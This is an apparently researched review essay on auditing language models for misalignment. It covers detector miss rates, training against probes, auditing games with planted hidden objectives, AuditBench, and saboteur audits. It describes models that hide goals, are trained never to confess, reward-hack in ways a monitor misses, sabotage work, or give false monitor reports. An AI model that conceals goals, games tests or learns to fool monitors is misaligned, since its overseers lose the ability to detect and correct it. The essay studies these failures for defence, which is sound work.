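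Evidence from a model's internals may be especially easy to dismiss. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that decision-makers will probably need to see bad behaviour before they take strong and expensive action. If so, this is a serious problem for Filan's filter, because he wanted a verdict before the model behaved badly. The post acknowledges that detecting misalignment internally could persuade some people and help researchers study how to prevent it.

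### Why nobody knows the prior or the miss rate

Developers can estimate every quantity in the formula for a fault like sycophancy. They can train several models, use the models' conversations to identify the sycophantic ones, and count how many of those a probe passes. They can't estimate p or m for a model that hides a dangerous goal.

Measuring p directly would require training many models in the same way and finding out which were aligned. That would take a nearly perfect check, but p was supposed to help evaluate the check. Developers also train few frontier models and change the method each time. Suppose a company had trained 20 models with one method and knew for certain that none had a dangerous goal. A method that produces such goals 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing 20 models without one. So even this unrealistically good record would support a cautious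 estimate of only about 86% for p.

The miss rate has a different problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To measure how often a detector misses it, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith and colleagues argue that such examples don't yet exist.

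One difficulty is telling strategic deception from a learned habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go out and play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Seeing what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical could help distinguish the two. Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a language model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It might have been planning to conceal something, or only have picked up a habit of harsher wording. If it was a habit, a detector of strategic deception should not flag it, and counting that as a miss would give the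 wrong miss rate.

Researchers often get around models' reluctance to deceive by putting them in a story that encourages deception. But a model that lies in a story may only be following an instruction to play a liar. A prompt can also change what the model believes. If the model then contradicts an answer it gave elsewhere, it may be honestly reporting its new belief, in which case a researcher would be wrong to label the reply a lie.

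Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, without determining its intentions, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could also take labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models, but it may not work for later ones. Or researchers could plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors find it, which would measure a detection rate, but only for planted flaws. A detector tested on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, since this kind of generalization has often happened elsewhere in machine learning, but confirming it would still require examples of strategic deception.

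Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it a "key assumption" of model evaluation that existing auditing techniques can detect misalignment. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), if nobody knows what share of failures an audit detects, adding the newly found failures to the known ones gives only an upper limit on how aligned the system is. If the audit gets worse at detecting failures as models grow, measured alignment can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero.

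*Who Audits Whom* points out that a fault that reaches an audit is one that earlier checks missed, so the miss rate that matters is the one for misaligned models that passed those checks. Suppose behavioural tests catch 90 of 100 misaligned models, and a probe used on its own would catch the same 90. The probe then misses all ten of the models that get past the tests, so its miss rate on the models it is there to catch is 100%, not 10%. Combining checks therefore helps only to the extent that they fail on different models.

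In practice, companies estimate the values in the formula by judgement. Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 makes three main claims. The first, roughly a high p, is that the company's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that it pursues consistently. The second, roughly a pass, is that an alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals. The third, roughly a low m, is that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment. The company considers none of these claims sufficient alone.

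The evidence for the first claim is mostly a track record. Earlier Claude models had been in wide use, and Anthropic would have expected warning signs if any of them had been pursuing such goals. It acknowledges that a model might avoid any action that risks getting caught, and so leave no signs, but considers this very unlikely without some intermediate failures first. For the third claim, Anthropic cites a test in which the model tried to complete a hidden task alongside its assigned work while a monitor watched, and succeeded 18% of the time. It infers that a model with a real hidden goal and similar skill would almost certainly get caught at some point. This inference is reasonable for a model that tries often, but much less so for one that waits for a single good opportunity.

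Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave the track record less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. The company had also found it hard to produce consistently misaligned models on purpose, which had counted in favour of its training methods. But that work used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which the company said significantly limited its confidence that the finding would carry over. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

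## Can findings about one model be used to train the next?

What developers learn from finding a fault in a model may help them fix it. They can use it to change the training data, to alter the model's activations during training, or to reward the model based on a probe's output. Researchers have tried all three with some success, mostly on models much smaller than the best commercial ones. But the training may also make the tools developers would later use to check the result less reliable.

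### Changing the data

Preference training shows a model pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled as better, and adjusts the weights to favour whatever distinguishes the better ones. When the research institute Ai2 trained its open model Olmo 3 this way, the model became generally more capable but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this fault to individual pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested whether changes to the data made Olmo safer without losing its other gains. Ai2's September 2026 account presents the work as a demonstration of what open training data makes possible, so it is better evidence that people can trace a fault to its source than that they can fix it.

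Goodfire's predictive data debugging also forecasts, before the full training run, which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen. This is a modest answer to sceptics who say inspection can't show how a change in the training recipe would change the model. The method also found changes that nobody had thought to test for. For example, preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish.

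Leon Bergen of Goodfire gives much of the credit to Ai2, because anyone can reproduce the Olmo pipeline from end to end. The researchers could change one component and compare the result with Ai2's official models to see what effect the change had. The company that trained a commercial model could do the same, but an outside auditor rarely could.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes deleting bad training examples as a direct way to limit unwanted generalisation. But the same example can teach a model both useful and harmful things. For instance, reckless answers written in good French can still help a model learn French, so a developer with little other French data might want to keep them.

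### Altering activations during training

One way to keep the French and lose the recklessness is to interfere with the model's activations while it learns. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a version of this in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract one automatically, starting from nothing more than a description of the trait. They compare the model's activations in two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't:

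v = average h with the trait − average h without it

Subtracting v from a finished model's activations is ordinary steering. In "preventative steering", researchers add v during training, even though this pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, and stop adding it when training ends.

A simplified example shows why this might work. Suppose a model starts with a reading of 1 along the sycophancy direction and would need a reading of 5 to imitate its sycophantic training texts. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model reaches 5 by itself. If researchers add 4 units throughout training, the model can already imitate the sycophancy, so training has no error to correct in that direction. When they remove the 4 units, the reading falls back to 1.

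The same idea works with a written instruction in place of a vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses in Spanish and in capital letters. They added an instruction to the training examples saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When tested without the instruction, the trained model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. The researchers' explanation is that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, which reduced the pressure to change the model as a whole.

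Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach and deletes the unwanted concept while the model trains. Researchers compare activations before and after a trial round of training, pick out the directions in which they differ most, and have a person or another model judge which of those directions represent the concept. (They can also choose directions from a sparse autoencoder.) Then they train again with those directions removed. For one direction q of length 1, the calculation is

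h_new = h − (q · h) q

For the earlier toy activation h = (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) and the direction q = (0.6, 0, 0.8), q · h is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × q from h leaves (0.32, 0.1, −0.24), whose reading along q is zero. During training, the model has to learn its task without using that direction. Researchers stop deleting the direction when they deploy the model.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in nine experiments with models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In each experiment, the training data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on French answers that recommended dangerous extreme sports. They wanted the model to learn French without "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one kind of bad advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the results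 of each method with those of the original model, a model trained on the same data without either method, and a model trained on harmless French answers.

Riché and colleagues also tested their own method, which puts the unwanted trait into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they attach during training and then discard. On average across the nine experiments, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and CAFT did worse. The new adapters did better than all three, though the error margins were too wide to tell by how much. The CAFT result is not an exact test of the original method, because Riché and colleagues took the directions from their adapter instead of from a model trained on the task.

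Inoculation prompting requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so these averages do little to support the case for interpretability. That case is stronger when a prompt can't bring out the unwanted trait, for example because the model refuses to write hate speech. Riché and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind. In two of them, preventative steering did well and prompting was among the weakest methods. In the third, they tried to prevent sycophancy in a version of Gemma-2-27B that had not learned to follow instructions. Only the adapters helped, and only partly.

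Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly also tended to preserve less of the wanted one. A trait that seems to be gone may also only be dormant, and an ordinary test could miss it. After inoculation prompting, some models showed the unwanted trait again when their instructions resembled the training prompt, or even contradicted it.

### Rewarding a model for what a probe reads

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used probes to train Gemma-3-12B to invent fewer facts. Checking a long answer takes a lot of work because someone has to identify each claim and look it up. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro do this with web search for a sample of answers, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

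One probe marks the factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. If the probability is high, Gemma must keep, retract or correct the claim in a separate exchange. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic.

The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. This figure includes help from the probes after training, when Gemma drafted 32 responses to each suspect claim and the system chose among them. Out of every 100 false claims, 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer mistakes by itself. Another 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which reduced errors in the rest of the answer. The model retracted or corrected the last 13. With the same monitoring and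 inserted corrections, the original Gemma made roughly 30% fewer false claims, so about half of the benefit did not require retraining.

The side effects were small. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. Without inserted corrections, the trained model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so training had not made it say less. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers, it preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Repeated corrections occasionally made an answer degenerate. Gemini supplied both the probes' training labels and the final grades, so its errors could affect the results, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

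The probes' main advantage is their low cost. The researchers spent about $3,800 on calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. A developer could afford this kind of feedback throughout training, which a closed loop requires.

### Closed-loop training as a business

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, has the more ambitious aim of choosing what a model learns from each example. A model trained on arithmetic solutions written in the voice of a pirate, for instance, will get better at arithmetic and also talk more like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can break the change to the model into labelled parts, including unexpected ones, such as more frequent use of transitional phrases that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the improvement in arithmetic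 and discard the pirate voice. Eventually, another language model might make these choices, guided by a written constitution.

Deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work, because the model finds another way to represent what it learns from the data. Goodfire's principle is to avoid "fighting backprop" (backprop is the procedure that calculates how each weight should change). Goodfire reports that some ways of redirecting learning have held up in its experiments, but they mostly handle relatively simple behaviours. Labels can also go out of date as training changes the parts of the model they describe. The hallucination experiment is an encouraging early result for using internal readings in training. But it is only indirect evidence for the larger plan, because it rewards finished responses rather than selecting what the model learns from each example.

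Goodfire sells this kind of work. Its paper *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for detecting models that cheat at their tasks. The website that hosts the paper also offers demonstrations and pricing for a platform called Silico. In November 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

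On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside groups that would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, and that description seems fair. Debugging a training run is useful, but a company that helped fix a model is not the obvious choice to certify it.

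### When the check becomes the target

Yudkowsky stated the main objection to this approach in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". Goodfire agrees that the naive version fails, because a model learns to fool a probe if developers adjust the model's weights directly to lower the probe's reading.

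In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers trained models on tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Their monitor caught only some of the hacking. When they penalised or filtered out the responses it flagged, detectable hacking almost disappeared but undetectable hacking remained common. A developer who looked only at the monitor would have thought the problem was solved.

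Their alternative, which resembles Riché and colleagues' adapters, lets the model learn to hack but steers that learning into a part that the researchers delete before deployment. With that part in place, the models hacked openly and did not learn to avoid the monitor. After it was removed, they hacked less than models trained with any other method in the study, and still did the intended tasks better than the original model.

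A developer can also leave the check out of training, use it only at the end, and start again whenever a model fails. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this is much safer, and compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts the same sentence on a poster, along with the prize, which gives people who don't speak French a reason to look up the translation.

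Take the earlier example in which training produces an aligned model 20% of the time and the check passes 95% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The chance that a run produces a model that passes is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27

Developers who retrain until a model passes will need about 3.7 runs on average (1/0.27). If the runs are independent and none of them trains the model to pass, the final model still has a 70% chance of being aligned, the same as Bayes' rule gives for a single pass.

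If selection pressure raises the miss rate to 50%, the chance of a pass becomes 0.19 + 0.40 = 0.59, and only 32% of the models that pass are aligned. Developers would also need just 1.7 runs on average to get a pass, so the process would seem to them to have improved.

Training on the check can still be worthwhile if it makes enough models better. The last row of this table shows a hypothetical case in which it triples the share of aligned models but raises the miss rate to 50%.

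| Use of the check | Aligned before the check | Miss rate | Average runs until a pass | Aligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 20% | 10% | 3.7 | 70% |
| In training, with no real improvement | 20% | 50% | 1.7 | 32% |
| In training, with a large improvement | 60% | 50% | 1.3 | 74% |

A fivefold rise in the miss rate cancels out a fivefold rise in the odds of alignment. Here the odds start at 1 to 4, so training would have to raise them to 5 to 4, a 56% chance of alignment, just to offset the higher miss rate. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues more generally that some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are better kept in reserve. Developers see only how many models pass, and that number rises whether the models have improved or the check has got worse.

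Independence is also a generous assumption, as a commenter on the Alice and Bob post pointed out. If alignment is easy, many methods may work, and if it is hard, perhaps none will. Suppose the developers' method is equally likely to work 40% of the time or never. The average success rate is still 20%. In the good case, 86% of models that pass are aligned. In the bad case none are, but a misaligned model will pass after ten runs on average. Developers who retry until a model passes therefore have only about a 43% chance of getting an aligned one, instead of 70%. A long series of failures is a sign that they are in the bad case and should stop.

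### Keeping some tools back

A check becomes less reliable the more training favours models that pass it. Using inspection to find bad preference pairs, as Goodfire did with Olmo, weakens the check only slightly, because the pairs are fixed before training starts and the new model isn't rewarded for passing inspection. Filtering is riskier when the model produces its own training examples, as in the reward-hacking study, because the model then learns from whatever gets past the filter.

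Preventative steering doesn't reward concealment either. But a model could still pick up the trait through other directions, so a low reading along the steered direction would be weaker evidence than before that the trait is absent. The problem is clearer with CAFT, which forces the model to learn without the deleted directions. If the model learns the unwanted trait anyway, checking those directions is a poor way to detect it.

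Training is most likely to make a probe unreliable when the probe supplies the reward. Prasad and colleagues tried to limit this risk by reading activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The new model could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its activations alone. After training, the reward probes worked as well on the new model's activations as on the original's. This is good evidence against the claim that any training with a probe ruins it. But the researchers acknowledge that more training might change the result, and they trained Gemma to correct factual errors, so the experiment did not test the method on a model with a goal it had reason to hide.

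Goodfire's proposed safeguard is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute, whereas a test before release can be slow and thorough. In the example where selection had raised the miss rate to 50%, suppose developers run a second check, kept out of training, on the models that passed the first. If it passes 95% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones, the chance that a model passing both checks is aligned rises from 32% to 82%. If it instead misses every misaligned model that the first check missed, the chance falls slightly, to about 31%.

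The two sets of tools may well miss the same models. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, which limits how different the tools can be. It puts more hope in interpretability agents, AI systems that could spend a long time investigating a model, but says all such solutions are hypothetical until researchers have tested them extensively.

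A check also stays in reserve only as long as developers don't use it to guide changes to training. Redwood Research lists being able to test fixes against a detector as one benefit of having it, and says this benefit grows with the detector's robustness. But each time developers change the training recipe because a model failed the reserved check, they select a little for models that pass it. OpenAI will have to decide whether to use its new assessors' methods to guide fixes or keep them in reserve. METR plans to search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed. If OpenAI uses METR's methods to improve the next run, it will need other methods to judge the result.

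## Do the tools find hidden flaws that researchers planted?

Researchers can test auditing tools by deliberately training a flaw into a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. They call the exercise an auditing game and the flawed model a model organism, by analogy with the mice that biologists study in place of people. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can measure how often auditors using each tool find it or miss it, and compare the tools.

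Auditors can also talk to a model and sometimes search its training data, so a tool that reads activations is worth the effort only if it finds something those methods miss.

### The hidden-objectives game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted flaw. The flaw was a tendency to exploit supposed errors in reward models, which are AI systems that imitate human raters and score a chatbot's answers during training. The organisers invented 52 of these errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on documents describing the errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

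The model went on to exploit the other five. The only thing connecting the 52 behaviours was the belief that reward models liked them, so the organisers concluded that the model had a general objective of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. They also trained it never to admit to this objective.

After an open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the behaviours and asked it to explain the cause and list any other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that had a sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no training data, failed. This suggests that the data mattered a lot, but the teams' access to the model also varied, and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams.

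The best team used a sparse autoencoder and needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the dictionary directions that became active, and found one that responded to training documents about reward model errors. But Anthropic later found these documents equally well by using the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query.

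The sparse autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the auditor started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for the omelette recipe only turns up other recipes. But some of the directions active while the model writes the recipe are about reward model errors. By switching these on and off, Anthropic showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate, which neither conversation nor a search of the data could have established.

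Conversation did provide some good clues, though. Auditors can "prefill" an answer by writing its first words and having the model continue. When they prefilled the start of a private note, the model's continuation sometimes showed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. The model also disclosed more when they had it write the user's side of the conversation, because it had been trained in secrecy only as the assistant.

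People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced them with an AI agent that had chat, data search and interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both data search and interpretability tools were important for finding the objective. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, since the developers had also used this game while building it.

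### Turning activations into text and back

The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents used to plant the flaw, but failed with one trained on a corpus without them (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). This is a serious limitation, because an auditor looking for an unknown flaw can't ensure that the training data includes the right documents, which may not even exist.

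A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one copy of the model, the verbaliser, to describe an activation and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from the description. If h is the original and ĥ is the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of

error = |h − ĥ|²

which is the squared distance between them. For the earlier toy activation h = (0.8, 0.1, 0.4), a reconstruction of (0.7, 0.1, 0.6) has an error of 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.05. Researchers compare the average error with what they would get by always guessing the average activation:

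fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error / average error of that guess)

If the guess has an average error of 0.2 and the reconstructions average 0.05, the NLA explains 75% of the variance.

At first neither copy can do its job, and the verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. So the researchers start with ordinary supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the reconstructions typically explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

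Reinforcement learning then replaces the summaries. The verbaliser writes descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to use the new descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from its starting point helps keep the verbaliser's text readable. By the end, the NLAs in the study explained 60–80% of the variance.

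The reward used to train natural language autoencoders (NLAs) doesn't require their descriptions to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports experiments that started from deliberately bad summaries, and the results cast doubt on the method if they hold at larger scale. An auditor can still use an unreliable description as a lead and check it by other means, as Anthropic did when it used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

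Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the hidden-objectives game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text without the planted documents. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited reward model errors. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

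In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found a description that mentioned known reward model biases. Conversation had almost never revealed this information. The result is probably the best evidence so far that an internal tool can help an audit when the training data is unavailable, although about six in seven attempts still failed.

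The NLA was much less useful to auditors who could search the right data. When they had only the pretraining corpus, which contained the planted documents, search alone worked well and the NLA was almost a distraction. Auditors did worse when they also had data from later stages of training, because they mostly searched that instead, and here the NLA raised their success rate. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found in any condition, so it mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen with its cause.

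The NLA also benefited from information that an auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have. The researchers trained it at a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located the concept of reward model bias. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) compared the descriptions with the original text in simpler tests. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The NLA had recovered information in Qwen's activations that Qwen couldn't report when given the text.

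Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. So an auditor with a strong enough model might learn as much from having it read the transcript as from using the tools, at least for this kind of question.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA could tell when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. In support, they cite a study in which NLAs and several other internal tools were no better than a transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If that result holds more widely, internal tools would be less useful to auditors, who mostly want to know how a model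 will behave in situations they haven't tested.

More training doesn't necessarily help either. On some tests, including the one about the period of a book, performance fell after the early rounds even though reconstruction kept improving. A description that repeats the input text, for instance, can help rebuild an activation, but an auditor learns nothing new from it.

### Asking questions about activations

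An auditor can't choose what an NLA describes. Activation oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) presented in *Activation Oracles*, answer specific questions, such as whether a model is keeping a secret. An oracle is a copy of the model that researchers have trained to take activations as part of its input. Its prompt contains the question and some placeholder symbols. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

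h_new = h + |h| · v / |v|

Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h gives v the same length as h. For example, if h = (3, 4), its length is 5. If v = (0, 2), the formula rescales it to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). This lets the oracle read activations from different layers without anyone adjusting their size by hand.

Researchers train each oracle on about a million examples whose answers they can get from the text. Some are questions about a model's instructions, others are yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and in the rest the oracle must give the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. Karvonen and colleagues then used the oracles on models with planted secrets that did not appear in the text. They hadn't trained the oracles on activations from any of these models.

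In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model secretly followed encoded instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle beat the earlier interpretability methods in all three secret-keeping tests, but it matched or beat the best conversational method in only two. In that very simple method, researchers made the model write the user's message and supplied an opening such as "The secret is...".

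The oracle also did about as well as an existing tool at identifying what kind of bad advice researchers had trained six models to give. Its input was the difference between each model's activations before and after the training. Both tools did slightly better than conversational methods. However, they needed a copy of the model from before the training, which a developer will normally have but an outside auditor may not.

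An oracle's answers can be hard to trust. Karvonen and colleagues found that it often guesses wrongly and doesn't indicate when it is unsure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian may just give a plausible reply, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian received no such cue. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that measuring what oracles contribute is also difficult, because an oracle may infer the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor could have just read the text.

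### AuditBench

Results from one hidden objective and a few secrets may not carry over to other flaws. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore created 56 flawed versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise.

To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, before this second stage, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

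An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run it could chat with the model, and at the end of the run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool available besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with many prompts at once | 58.0% |
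| Making the model write users' messages, with many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the model's answers, with many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second AI model to write up to 100 varied prompts for the investigator, and didn't look inside the model being tested. Most of their advantage came from models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

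Internal tools helped on the easiest targets, the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. The five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models given the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 points. Activation oracles and a form of steering based on prefilled confessions worked best, while sparse autoencoders helped little.

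For one of the easier models, which was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone revealed the scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, but prefilling with many prompts revealed it in 15 runs without access to the model's internals. None of the internal tools helped to find the models' special treatment of Anthropic researchers. For two of these models, making the model write users' messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

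A useful clue did not always lead to a correct guess. One model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked out directions about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The investigator also left some good tools unused. For example, it never tried making the model continue plain text in two-thirds of the runs where it could.

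Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator makes of it the "tool-to-agent gap". The poor results for sparse autoencoders may therefore reflect Haiku 4.5's limitations as much as the tool's, and a better investigator might do more with the same clues. But it would probably also ask better questions in ordinary chat, so internal tools might not gain the most.

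### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on examples of a flaw changes a small and interpretable part of its representations, which may make planted flaws easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Developers don't usually create flaws this way. In the hidden-objectives game, a small set of documents accounted for everything that was wrong with the model. If a model instead becomes sycophantic because thousands of raters slightly prefer flattery, there may be no document that reveals the flaw.

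One remedy is to mix ordinary conversations into the training data. Karvonen and colleagues did this for many of their test models, using 50–90% ordinary chat. This makes the planted behaviour less conspicuous, but the researchers still chose a single behaviour that they could describe in advance.

Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. On average, the models' conversation quality scores had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural their reasoning looked had fallen to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with preference training, which did significantly less damage.

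The damage also affects how well the tools work. Wang and colleagues tested the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into predictions of the next word, on a separate set of 19 models. It revealed planted behaviours better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76), so a badly made test model can make an internal tool look worse than it is. But some models trained on documents had traces of the planted behaviour in their activations even on unrelated text, which would make the tools look better than they are. The success rate on planted flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on natural ones.

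### False alarms on clean models

Auditors in these games also benefit from knowing that there is something to find. All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator can make ten guesses and succeed if only one is right. The same procedure would produce ten false accusations against a model without a flaw. Some tools also produce false evidence. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

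In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two that were benign. An automated tool held about 2,100 test conversations, and the auditor had two hours to study the results. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models, so he classified all five correctly.

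The benign models raised some suspicion. One gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and the auditor would have followed this up in a real audit. The automated tool's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, and the auditor caught the other two by reading individual conversations. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so this was also an easy test.

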